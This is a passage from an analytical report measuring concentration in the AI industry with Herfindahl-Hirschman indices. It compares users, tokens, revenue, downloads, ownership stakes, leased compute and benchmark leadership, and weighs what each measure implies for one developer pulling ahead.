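The number of distinct people could be as low as 1.2 billion, if everyone who uses another assistant also uses ChatGPT, or as high as 3.46 billion, if nobody uses more than one. ChatGPT therefore reaches between 35% and 100% of the people who use any of the five. The HHI is 2,770 in both cases, so it doesn't show what share of users ChatGPT reaches (this report's calculation).

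Light use makes the problem worse. If 100 people each open assistant A twenty times a month and 60 of them also open assistant B once, A has 62.5% of the combined monthly user count and B has 37.5%, which makes B look like a serious rival and gives an HHI of about 5,310. By sessions, A has 97% and B has 3%, for an HHI of about 9,430 (this report's calculation).

Korinek and Vipra list slow switching among the reasons a market can tip towards one firm. But if most people already use two assistants every week, they can move their work from one to the other with almost no effort, and a leader's share is less secure than it looks. A survey asking people which assistants they had used that week, and for how long, would measure this overlap much better than company announcements do.

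### What counts as an active user

OpenAI reports weekly ChatGPT users, while the other companies report monthly users. A product's monthly count is always at least as large as its weekly count, so the table understates OpenAI's share. If ChatGPT had 20% more monthly users than weekly ones (another invented figure), its share would rise to 39% and the index to about 2,890. Press reports often omit the period. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) ran on 31 July, but The News in Data dates the billionth weekly user to August.

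The companies also differ in what they count as use. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Gemini comes with Android phones, so some of their users may have come across the assistant while doing something else. SpaceX's filing doesn't explain how it counts people who use Grok inside X. By the companies' own figures, Meta AI reached a billion users 20 months after launch, compared with about 41 for Gemini and 44 for ChatGPT. Meta AI's faster growth is better evidence of the reach of Meta's existing apps than of the quality of its models.

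The firm Sensor Tower uses the same method to estimate the use of every app. It estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million. Google's own figure for Gemini that month was 36% higher.

| Counts used for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | HHI | ChatGPT's users ÷ Gemini's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Google's own counts, with Sensor Tower's for Claude | 4,200 | 1.3 |
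| Sensor Tower's estimates for all three | 4,240 | 1.7 |

Both rows are this report's calculations. The choice of method hardly changes the index, but it doubles ChatGPT's lead over Gemini, from a third to two-thirds.

Even a perfect count of users would give the same weight to a person who asks one question a week as to one who runs several AI agents all day. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating longer tasks. They found that more than 10% of its users manage three or more agents at once at some point in a week. The share of individual users who have asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

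User counts also miss software that calls a model directly. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude had 22% as many users as ChatGPT in May. Yet in the second quarter, which includes May, Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion was 1.7 times OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Similarweb, another firm that estimates traffic, estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. No app can sustain seventeenfold annual growth for long, because the number of potential users is limited. If a takeoff came after most of the world already used AI, shares of users would change little, but shares of tokens could still shift because there is no fixed limit on how much text a model can process for one person.

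### Tokens on one router

The best-known public figures on tokens, the units of text that models process, come from the routing service OpenRouter. Akimitsu calculated an HHI of 1,149 from OpenRouter's provider shares for 20 July 2026. The largest provider had 19% and no other reached 16%. This HHI is equivalent to 8.7 equal-sized firms, the least concentrated result so far. It is a lower bound because Akimitsu's sum of squares omits the small providers that OpenRouter groups together.

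Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about AI competition is focused on the wrong layer, because models are the least concentrated layer of the industry, well below the inputs further up the supply chain. Cloud services score 1,410 on the same scale, chip-design software 2,030 and the fast memory used in AI chips 4,174. But the ranking depends heavily on the router. With Du's index for model services, 2,086 in early 2026, models would rank slightly above design software. With the revenue index of 3,590 for four developers, they would come close to memory. Chip packaging and chip-printing machines would still be far more concentrated, so Akimitsu's conclusion holds for the top of the supply chain but is less well supported for models.

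OpenRouter is a poor sample of AI use because its customers are likely to spread their use more widely across models than others do. A router is most useful to customers who want to compare models, switch between them or buy whatever is cheapest, while a company that has settled on one developer's model can buy from that developer or through a cloud company. OpenRouter also doesn't carry the traffic of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, their study of open models. They found its user base and choice of models limited, and its figures skewed towards models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

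In July, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had about 66% of activity on the router, and American developers had 33%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI together therefore had at most a third, in the same quarter that OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in $27 billion. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot of one platform.

The effect of the bias depends on the router's share of all tokens. If the router carried 5% of all tokens, and a developer had 10% of the router's traffic and 50% of the rest, that developer would have 48% of the total (the inputs are invented). Totals announced by the large developers would cover the missing traffic, but adding them up would raise a version of the active-user problem. A total for all of Google's products would include summaries that appear above search results whether or not anyone asked for them.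 An agent that rereads a long file at every step also reads far more tokens than it writes, so a developer that counts both looks much bigger than one that counts only the tokens its models write.

### Cheap tokens and expensive ones

Token prices differ by a factor of thousands, so the developer that serves the most tokens may earn the least revenue. If developer A serves 80 million tokens at $0.10 per million and developer B serves 20 million at $5 per million, A serves 80% of the tokens but earns $8, while B earns $100.

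| Denominator | A | B | A's share (%) | B's share (%) | HHI | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 80 million | 20 million | 80 | 20 | 6,800 | A |
| Revenue | $8 | $100 | 7.4 | 92.6 | 8,630 | B |

The prices and quantities are invented, and the results are this report's calculations. Both indices are far above the US threshold. A different firm is dominant on each measure, but an analyst who saw only the two index values might conclude that the market had one dominant firm and that revenue confirmed it.

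Measuring shares by completed tasks gives a third result. If A's model needs four times as many tokens as B's to finish the same task, the two complete the same number of tasks and the HHI is 5,000. A model that uses more tokens to work through each problem can therefore gain token share without completing more tasks.

B's price is the figure in the example most relevant to locality. Customers who pay fifty times as much per token presumably get something from B that A can't offer, and a developer that had pulled ahead could charge that much. A strong brand or a shortage of chips could also explain the high price. Comparing the two models on the same tasks would show which explanation is right.

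Real markets show a milder version of the same gap. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models, whose developers sell access without releasing the weights, had 80% of use and 95% of revenue. The more expensive group therefore led on both measures, and the shares imply that closed models earned nearly five times as much per unit of use as open ones (this report's calculation). Chinese open-weight models had a 66% share on OpenRouter in July 2026, far above the 20% for all open models in that research. Open models may have gained substantial use in between, or the two figures may describe different customers.

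### Downloads of open models

Nobody can count the tokens that people generate on their own machines, so researchers usually count downloads instead. Longpre and colleagues used the complete download records for June 2020 to August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The records cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Raw downloads are a bad measure of use because software often fetches old models automatically. One popular program downloads a small Meta model every time its developers test a change. The researchers therefore counted at most one download per user per day. Their main results include only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

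Concentration fell for several years and then began to rise. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads, and the HHI across developers started at about 3,000 in 2021. (The paper gives 0.3 and 0.6 for "the national and developer level", respectively, but three firms with at most 60% of downloads can't produce a developer index of 0.6, so the order is probably reversed.) The index dropped sharply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, brought in thousands of hobbyists who made their own variants. It rose in 2025 as users moved to models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen.

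Download concentration was still low after that rise. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten largest names on the site had 53.4% of downloads, led by LM Studio's community account with 16.4% and DeepSeek with 9.6%. Their squared shares add up to about 460, and the rest could add at most 100, so the HHI was between 460 and 570 (this report's calculation).

LM Studio, the largest account on that list, doesn't train models. It and two other accounts, which together have 24.4% of downloads, mostly repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would raise the index. In the extreme case, if all three repackaged only DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek would have 34% of downloads and the HHI would be at most about 1,330 (this report's calculation), still below the US threshold.

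Few of these downloads are of models near the frontier. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, while the mean was about 20 billion because a few users download very large models. Hundreds of developers can make a small model that recognises objects in photographs, but that is little evidence of how many could match the best general model.

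A high index for downloads also implies less control by the developer than a high index for users of a hosted service like ChatGPT. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls and can change the model or cut people off, but DeepSeek can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. If all downloads were of one DeepSeek model, the HHI would be 10,000, yet control would be spread among everyone who had a copy, though all the copies would share the same flaws.

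### Leaders in different kinds of work

An earlier test of Eric Drexler's picture of AI as separate services was whether different developers lead in different tasks. Among open models, they do to some extent. Stable Diffusion became popular for images, OpenAI's Whisper for speech and DeepSeek's reasoning models for text. But these are specialised products, and the closed assistants most people use handle text, images and speech in a single product.

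An index over all tasks can hide monopolies in individual tasks. If four kinds of task are equally large and a different developer serves all of each, the HHI is 10,000 for every task but 2,500 overall. One developer could in principle dominate coding and another translation, even with Akimitsu's overall index of 1,149.

AI research matters more for locality than other tasks do, because a developer that led only in AI research could pull away from the others. A lead only in image generation probably wouldn't be enough. An overall token index gives both tasks the same weight per token, but research's share of the total may be rising because its token use is growing fast. Within OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 13 times as many for the median employee in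 a legal role.

### Counting models released

Akimitsu also gives an index of about 490 for 2025, which comes from counting how many frontier models each developer released. It uses Epoch AI's database, which lists 164 such models for that year. An index of 490 is equivalent to about 20 equal developers with eight releases each. (Grouped by country, with 79 Chinese and 68 American models, the 2025 index is between 4,040 and 4,150 by this report's calculation.)

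The index is low because every release counts once, however much computing power went into it and however many people use it. Suppose one developer released four models in 2025 and twenty others released eight each. That also makes 164 models, and the HHI is 482 (this report's calculation). The developer with four releases has the smallest share, 2.4%, and the index would be the same if its models were a year ahead of all the others.

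Counting releases can even reward the wrong behaviour. A developer that publishes the same model in five sizes may get five entries, while one that spends the year on a single much stronger system gets one. A developer that stops releasing models gets none, although a local takeoff might well start with a developer keeping its models for its own research.

The release count measures how many organisations know how to build a model good enough for Epoch AI's list. About twenty do, which is a lot and makes it less likely that only one firm holds the basic knowledge. Akimitsu takes the count as a sign that the model layer is competitive, which is a stronger conclusion than the count supports.

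### Tokens that never reach a customer

These indices exclude the tokens that a developer's models process for the developer itself, and at OpenAI that use is growing very fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and that the 90th percentile was over $7,000. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median for October at $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

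That is roughly a fourfold rise in two months, which fits the trend Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Before June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the humans' working time in the research organisation. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour there, and in October they ran for 5.7 per researcher.

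OpenAI doesn't give a total, so this report makes a rough estimate. In August, the 90th percentile of use was nearly twelve times the median. If use follows a lognormal distribution with that spread, the mean is about six times the median, or $15,000 per person per day in October. A hypothetical research organisation of 1,000 people would then use about $950 million of AI in a quarter of 63 working days, nearly a tenth of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. If internal use kept doubling every month and sales stayed constant, internal use would exceed sales in under four months. It can't keep doubling for long because OpenAI has a limited number of chips, but the estimate suggests that internal tokens are already too many to ignore.

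These figures measure activity, and research progress could be growing much more slowly. List prices are also higher than OpenAI's computing costs. Its "researchers" include managers and infrastructure staff. In the September data, only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and some researchers interviewed for the November report complained of "AI slop".

No other developer publishes figures in the same units. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI R&D by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Nobody can convert that percentage into tokens. Leaving out internal tokens distorts the shares only if developers use different fractions of their tokens internally.

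Suppose A and B each serve 50 tokens to customers. Then A moves most of its capacity to its own research, serving customers 20 tokens and using 80 itself. The index of tokens served rises from 5,000 to about 5,920, and B appears to lead with 71%. But A has 67% of all tokens and is using four-fifths of its own to improve its next model (this report's calculation). OpenAI was not shifting capacity from customers to research in this way in the autumn of 2026. Its researchers' use of agents roughly quadrupled between August and October, while ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users.

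## Who counts as one actor: ownership stakes, shared data centres and countries

Every index so far starts from a list of separate developers, and how that list is drawn up can matter as much as the choice of denominator. The five labs in Epoch AI's compute estimates score 2,220 as separate companies, but all five are American, so they score 10,000 if each country counts as one actor. Companies that own part of a competitor or run their models on a competitor's chips are harder to classify.

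### Stakes without votes

Amazon and Google both sell models that compete with Anthropic's Claude, and together they own 28% of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, cites the final prospectus, which puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. When the share sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had bought another 147 million shares. If the prospectus percentages exclude those shares, the stakes are now about 14.4% and 13.3% (this report's calculation). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but it can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%. Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the listing.

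Neither company can vote its shares. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders set up holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's shares carry a right to profits. If either company sells its non-voting shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting shares.

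Ownership and control are also separate at OpenAI. Microsoft owns about 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation 26%, but only the foundation appoints the board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's funding rounds, according to the company's October 2025 statement, reproduced by invest24. The stake was still about 27% at the end of March 2026, according to bubbles.town's report on Microsoft's quarterly filing. The money OpenAI was raising in November will dilute the stake again unless Microsoft buys more.

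### The modified HHI

The ordinary HHI treats two companies as either fully separate or fully merged. The modified HHI, which is derived from a variant of Cournot's model, covers the cases in between. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop developed it in the 1980s for joint ventures, and Salop and Daniel O'Brien later extended it to partial ownership stakes.

Suppose firm j receives a fraction β of firm k's profits but has no say in k's decisions. An extra unit from j lowers the price of k's output as well as j's own, and j now bears a fraction β of k's loss. Firm j therefore stops expanding earlier, at the point where

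P + P′(qⱼ + βqₖ) = cⱼ

Its margin rises from sⱼ/ε to (sⱼ + βsₖ)/ε, while firm k follows the same rule as before. Weighting each firm's margin by its share and adding them up gives the old average plus βsⱼsₖ/ε. The index that matches this average is

modified HHI = HHI + β × sⱼ × sₖ

DeepMind had 25.8% of the five labs' compute and Anthropic 19.4%. A silent 10% stake would add 0.1 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 50 points, while a full merger would add 2 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 1,000. The next table applies the formula to the real stakes. The Microsoft row combines today's stake with the 2023 revenue shares that Korinek and Vipra cite.

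| Owner and company | Stake (%) | Shares used (%) | Added by a silent stake | Added by a full merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4 | 25.8 and 19.4 of compute | 67 | 1,001 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6 | 0 and 19.4 of compute | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27 | 30 and 39 of revenue | 316 | 2,340 |

All the additions are this report's calculations. If Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI is treated as silent, the revenue index is about 2,790, much closer to the 2,470 when the companies are counted separately than to the 4,810 when they are counted as one.

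Amazon adds nothing to the modified HHI because it isn't one of the five labs, so its share is zero. The index covers only competition between companies on the same list, so Amazon's importance to Anthropic as a chip supplier doesn't affect it.

Control changes the answer drastically. Suppose firm j has the same 10% stake but also makes all of firm k's decisions. It keeps ten cents of each dollar that k earns and the whole of each dollar that it earns itself, so it would have k give up as much as ten dollars of profit to gain one dollar of its own. In the formula, k's margin becomes (sₖ + sⱼ/β)/ε, and the total addition is

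(β + 1/β) × sⱼ × sₖ

With a 10% stake in the DeepMind and Anthropic example, the addition is 10.1 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 5,050 points, five times the effect of a merger. When β equals 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary merger formula. The 5,050 figure is an extreme case, because company law usually stops a controlling owner from running a firm against the interests of its other shareholders. If k's directors had to maximise k's own profits, the addition would fall back to 50. It is therefore hard to judge a stake's effect from its size without knowing who makes the firm's decisions. Formally, Google makes none of Anthropic's decisions.

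Microsoft has invested in both leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment for the quarter to June, and it bought more shares in the private placement alongside the listing. If both stakes are silent, meaning they give Microsoft no influence over either company, they add nothing to the index for OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither company's managers gain from the other's sales. If Microsoft could influence both boards, it would have a reason to make the two companies compete less hard with each other.

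### What a stake leaves out

Google and Amazon earn money from Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on those sales.

Anthropic owes the committed rent "regardless of actual usage", so Google receives it even if Gemini takes customers from Claude. This gives Google little reason to hold Gemini back, at least while Anthropic can pay. The fees, however, rise and fall with Claude's sales, so Google's interest in those sales is somewhat larger than 13.4% implies.

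Anthropic's prospectus also warns that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first, and that they may learn things about its operations that help their competing products. An antitrust agency would treat this flow of information as a possible harm. If ownership stakes and hosting deals leak Anthropic's methods, they make ordinary competition worse but also make a local takeoff less likely, because a cloud company that learns how the leading lab works can catch up sooner.

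European regulators have begun to cover these three channels: financial interest, influence and information. The Commission's April 2026 draft was its first guidance on minority holdings, according to Reed Smith. It sets a safe harbour for stakes below 5%, unless they come with extra rights or links. Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's stakes are well above that. But the guidance applies only when a company is carrying out a merger, so Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic wouldn't trigger it alone. It would matter if Google tried to buy another of Anthropic's competitors, such as the French developer Mistral.

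The modified HHI is a rather narrow measure for studying takeoff. It measures how a stake changes a firm's incentive to expand output and lower prices, and compute shares are only a stand-in for output. It doesn't measure whether two labs would share research or pool their chips. A silent stake could still have a milder effect. If Anthropic pulled ahead, Google would own more than a tenth of the gains, which gives it less reason to race recklessly or to cut Anthropic off.

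### Chips that belong to a rival

SpaceXAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its Grok models. In May 2026 the company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the larger Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the compute that SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

The deal has since grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June the rent was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

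One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. The four-company index above subtracts $3.75 billion of rent from SpaceX's revenue. Subtracting $5.03 billion instead would raise the index by about 200 points (this report's calculation). The $5.03 billion is also about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, but Anthropic probably gets less than half of its chips from SpaceX, since Epoch AI suspects that it pays a large premium for them.

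The next table shows how the index changes when the same chips are attributed to different actors. All rows use Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, before the lease, so they don't describe today's fleets.

| Who counts as one actor | HHI | Leader | Leader's compute ÷ runner-up's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab, with Colossus 1 under SpaceXAI | 2,220 | OpenAI | 1.10 |
| Each lab, with Colossus 1 under Anthropic | 2,360 | OpenAI | 1.10 |
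| Anthropic and SpaceXAI together | 2,610 | Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 1.04 |
| Whole companies, with all of Google's and Meta's running chips | 2,550 | Google | 1.7 |
| Countries | 10,000 | United States | no runner-up |

These are this report's calculations. The fourth row uses 3.4 million H100-equivalents for Google and about 2 million for Meta. It counts some chips twice because Google rents part of its fleet to Anthropic.

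Counting Colossus 1 under its tenant, Anthropic, instead of its landlord, SpaceXAI, raises the index by only 140 points but greatly changes the two companies' relative compute. Anthropic has 4.7 times as much compute as SpaceXAI with the data centre, and would have 1.9 times as much if SpaceXAI took it back.

A fair rule is to credit chips to whoever can decide how they are used during the period in question. Neither side can give the required 90 days' notice until the initial periods of the two agreements end, in January and March 2027, so the earliest exits are in about early April and late May 2027. For a training run that finishes before April, the chips are Anthropic's. For a forecast of 2028, they could be either company's, so it makes sense to calculate the index both ways.

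SpaceX's options in a crisis depend on how fast the crisis develops. If a rival's lead took a year to become decisive, SpaceX could give Anthropic notice, wait three months and use the chips for Grok without breaking any agreement. If it took three weeks, notice would come too late, and SpaceX would have to breach the contract by cutting off Anthropic's access. It would then owe damages, but that might not deter it if it expected the rival to leave it behind for good. A court or a government could step in, but perhaps not within three weeks. Anthropic could prepare for both cases by spreading its work over several data centre providers, and it already rents from Amazon and Google, although both also compete with it.

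Matthew Barnett argues, about Amazon's cloud business, that a landlord normally has a strong reason to keep a tenant that provides a third of its revenue. By that argument, the Colossus lease might last for years. But the argument fails if the landlord can easily find another use for the capacity, and SpaceX says it can. When staff at the US securities regulator asked in late May about filing the Anthropic agreements as exhibits, SpaceX replied on 1 June that it didn't substantially depend on them, because other customers would easily take the capacity or it could use the chips for its own models. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had written a few days earlier that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The company apparently wanted to be able to take the chips back, whether for a better price or for its own research.

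The same reasoning applies to whether DeepMind or its parent, Alphabet, should count as the actor. Alphabet can move chips from YouTube's recommendations to DeepMind without notice, though it would lose advertising income. DeepMind's own compute is a better measure of what it can train now, while Alphabet's running fleet, minus what it has promised to cloud customers, is a better measure of what it could use in an emergency. On the second measure, Google probably has more in reserve than any other developer. OpenAI has no parent company with spare chips. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the $10 billion OpenAI brought Microsoft in the September quarter was as much as OpenAI's entire revenue. If OpenAI paid all of that money itself, it made up nearly half of OpenAI's costs.

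### When a country is the right unit

Akimitsu calculates the index for frontier models by developer and by developers' nationality, using the same release counts. The index by developer stays near 500, while the index by nationality rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. The two can differ this much because grouping developers by country adds to the index, for every pair in the same country, twice the product of their shares.

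The last part of that rise is uncertain. Akimitsu calls the 2026 figure provisional because it covers only 23 models, released up to July. If each model belongs to one country, the only split of 23 models that gives 5,539 is 16, 6 and 1. If one of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would be about 5,200, so moving a single model changes it by about 340 points (this report's calculation). The 2025 index, just over 4,000, is much firmer evidence because it covers 164 models, and it supports a real but smaller rise since 2023.

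Weighting models by training compute gives a similar result. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, so an index by country must be close to 5,000 or higher. Poleg splits each model's compute equally between the countries of the organisations behind it. Half the compute of a model from an American and a British organisation would therefore count as British, even if an American company owned both and made all the decisions.

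A country is the right actor when its government can make its companies act together and would do so in the situation that matters. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is an example. China produces about 99% of the world's low-purity gallium. In 2023 its government required licences for gallium exports, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Akimitsu writes that power in such cases takes the form of "an export license rather than a price". The number of Chinese companies refining gallium made no difference to an American buyer.

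American AI developers don't yet act as a single unit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers and chips, and they keep their methods secret from one another. If one of them automated its research, the other American labs would fall behind along with the Chinese ones, unless the US government forced the leader to share. An index by country would miss whatever part of the leader's gain came from other American companies. The individual developer is therefore the better unit for detecting a local takeoff in its early stages.

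The country becomes the better unit if a government takes over the labs, pools their chips or decides who may use their models. It could do this late in a takeoff, once officials understand what is at stake. The gap between the American and Chinese projects would then matter most, and differences between American labs would matter little. Passing a law or nationalising a company takes months, so a government could take control in a takeoff lasting years but perhaps not in one lasting weeks, unless it had prepared the necessary powers in advance.

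A developer's nationality can also be a poor guide to which government has power over its model. When an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it in Texas, an index based on developers' nationality counts the use as Chinese. But the Chinese government can't switch that copy off, and the American government could seize the servers. The location of the chips matters more than the location of the developers for control in a crisis, but less for who will build the next model.

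### A map of business ties

Companies can be grouped by their observed dealings with one another rather than by categories set in advance. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web for news and press releases about 36 model developers, going back to November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships, such as investments, partnerships and supply contracts, from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the map contains 4,520 organisations and about 37,500 ties.

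In the map, the HHI for ties between companies that concern AI models is 0.036 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 360 on the scale used here. That is equivalent to about 28 equal firms, which looks very competitive. But the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one company has everything), is 0.873, which looks extremely unequal. The top tenth of companies account for 84.6% of the ties.

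Both figures can be right because the Gini coefficient depends heavily on how many tiny companies are on the list, and the HHI hardly does. If 28 companies have equal shares, their HHI is 357 and their Gini coefficient is 0. Adding 1,176 companies with practically no ties, to reach the 1,204 on the map, leaves the HHI at 357 but raises the Gini coefficient to about 0.98 (this report's calculation), even though the 28 leaders and the competition between them haven't changed. This is the reverse of Hirschman's old complaint that the Gini coefficient is the same for four equal firms as for a hundred.

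The two measures also show different trends. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and both the Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share rose after 2023. But they also report that the equivalent number of firms trended upwards, which means that the HHI fell. This is probably because many small companies joined the network while more large ones shared the lead. The HHI is more relevant to locality, since a thousand new customers with one tie each don't bring the leader any closer to outrunning its main rivals.

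Neither figure measures market share. A tie counts the same whether it is a $120.5 billion lease or a pilot project announced in a press release, and a relationship reported in several different months counts several times. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably raise the index. The 1,204 companies include buyers as well as developers. IBM, for example, uses OpenAI's models in its consulting work.

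The index also comes out lower if each tie counts once for each of the two companies it links. A single developer that supplied every other company on the map would then have half of the total count, and the HHI would be only about 2,500 (this report's calculation). A complete monopoly over the supply of models would get about the same score as four equal firms.

The map is more useful for checking the list of actors than for measuring concentration. Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort organisations into clusters with many shared connections. It grouped OpenAI with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. Google and Meta each lead a separate cluster. Google is not in Anthropic's cluster, even though it has a 13.4% stake in the company. These results give some support to counting the four developers separately, but they are based on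 published deals, which don't show who would obey whom in an emergency.

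## Leadership in capability and how long it lasts

Computing power, revenue and even business ties come in units that analysts can add up and divide into shares, but capability does not. When one developer's model improves at mathematics, no other developer's model gets worse, so there is no fixed total to split.

Treating test scores as shares doesn't work either, because the resulting HHI depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. In mid-November 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 65, 62 and 61 on a widely used index, which gives an HHI of about 3,340, practically the same as for three equal firms. If the scale started at 60, the same models would score 5, 2 and 1, and the HHI would be about 4,690 (this report's calculations). Better substitutes are the time each developer spends in first place, the tests on which it leads, and the months its rivals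 need to catch up.

### First place in 2026

The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and ranks them by a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version, v5, on 27 October. It combines nine tests, and office work, coding, science and general knowledge each have a quarter of the weight.

Three developers were almost level at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports scores of 50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 49 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 had taken the lead by 8 February, according to Provenance Brief's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). By 21 February, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, according to Provenance Brief, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence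 Index* reports that it led by four points.

There is less evidence for the spring. A copy of the 31 May ranking, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 first with 61 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 second with 60. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had probably each led before Opus 4.8, because the 7 June scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* put Opus 4.7 a tenth of a point above Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 about three points above both.

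From then until late October, every leader was an Anthropic model. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other developer's best model. Claude Opus 5 edged past it on 24 July, though Artificial Analysis (2026) called the two effectively tied. Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with 66 points, the highest score Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured. *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026) reports that the next leader was Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September.

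Google took the lead on 28 October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a score of 59 for the model, one point more than Opus 5.5, though Google was offering it only to selected users. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first with 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| In first place from | Model | Developer | Score | Points ahead of the next developer | Days in first place |
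|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 50 | 1 | 38 |
| 8 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 53 | 2 | 13 |
| 21 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then probably Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI | 57 (Gemini) | 4 (Gemini) | 99 together |
| 31 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 65 | 5 | 45 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 61 | 2 | 39 |
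| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 66 | 5 | 21 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | 1 | 36 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 | 1 | 12 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 5 | 9 |

The day counts are this report's calculations, based on the assumption that GPT-5.2 led from 1 January and Opus 4.8 took the lead on 31 May, though it may have done so earlier. The counts end on 18 November, when Fable 5.2 was still first in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

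On any single day one model has 100% of first place, so the HHI is 10,000. Over the whole 321 days, twelve models held first place. If the three spring leaders had 33 days each, the HHI based on each model's share of days is about 1,020, equivalent to roughly ten equal leaders (this report's calculation). That figure would be unremarkable in a merger review, even though only one model led at a time. The index measures only how quickly the lead changes hands, so it would be just as low if each new leader were ten times as capable as the last.

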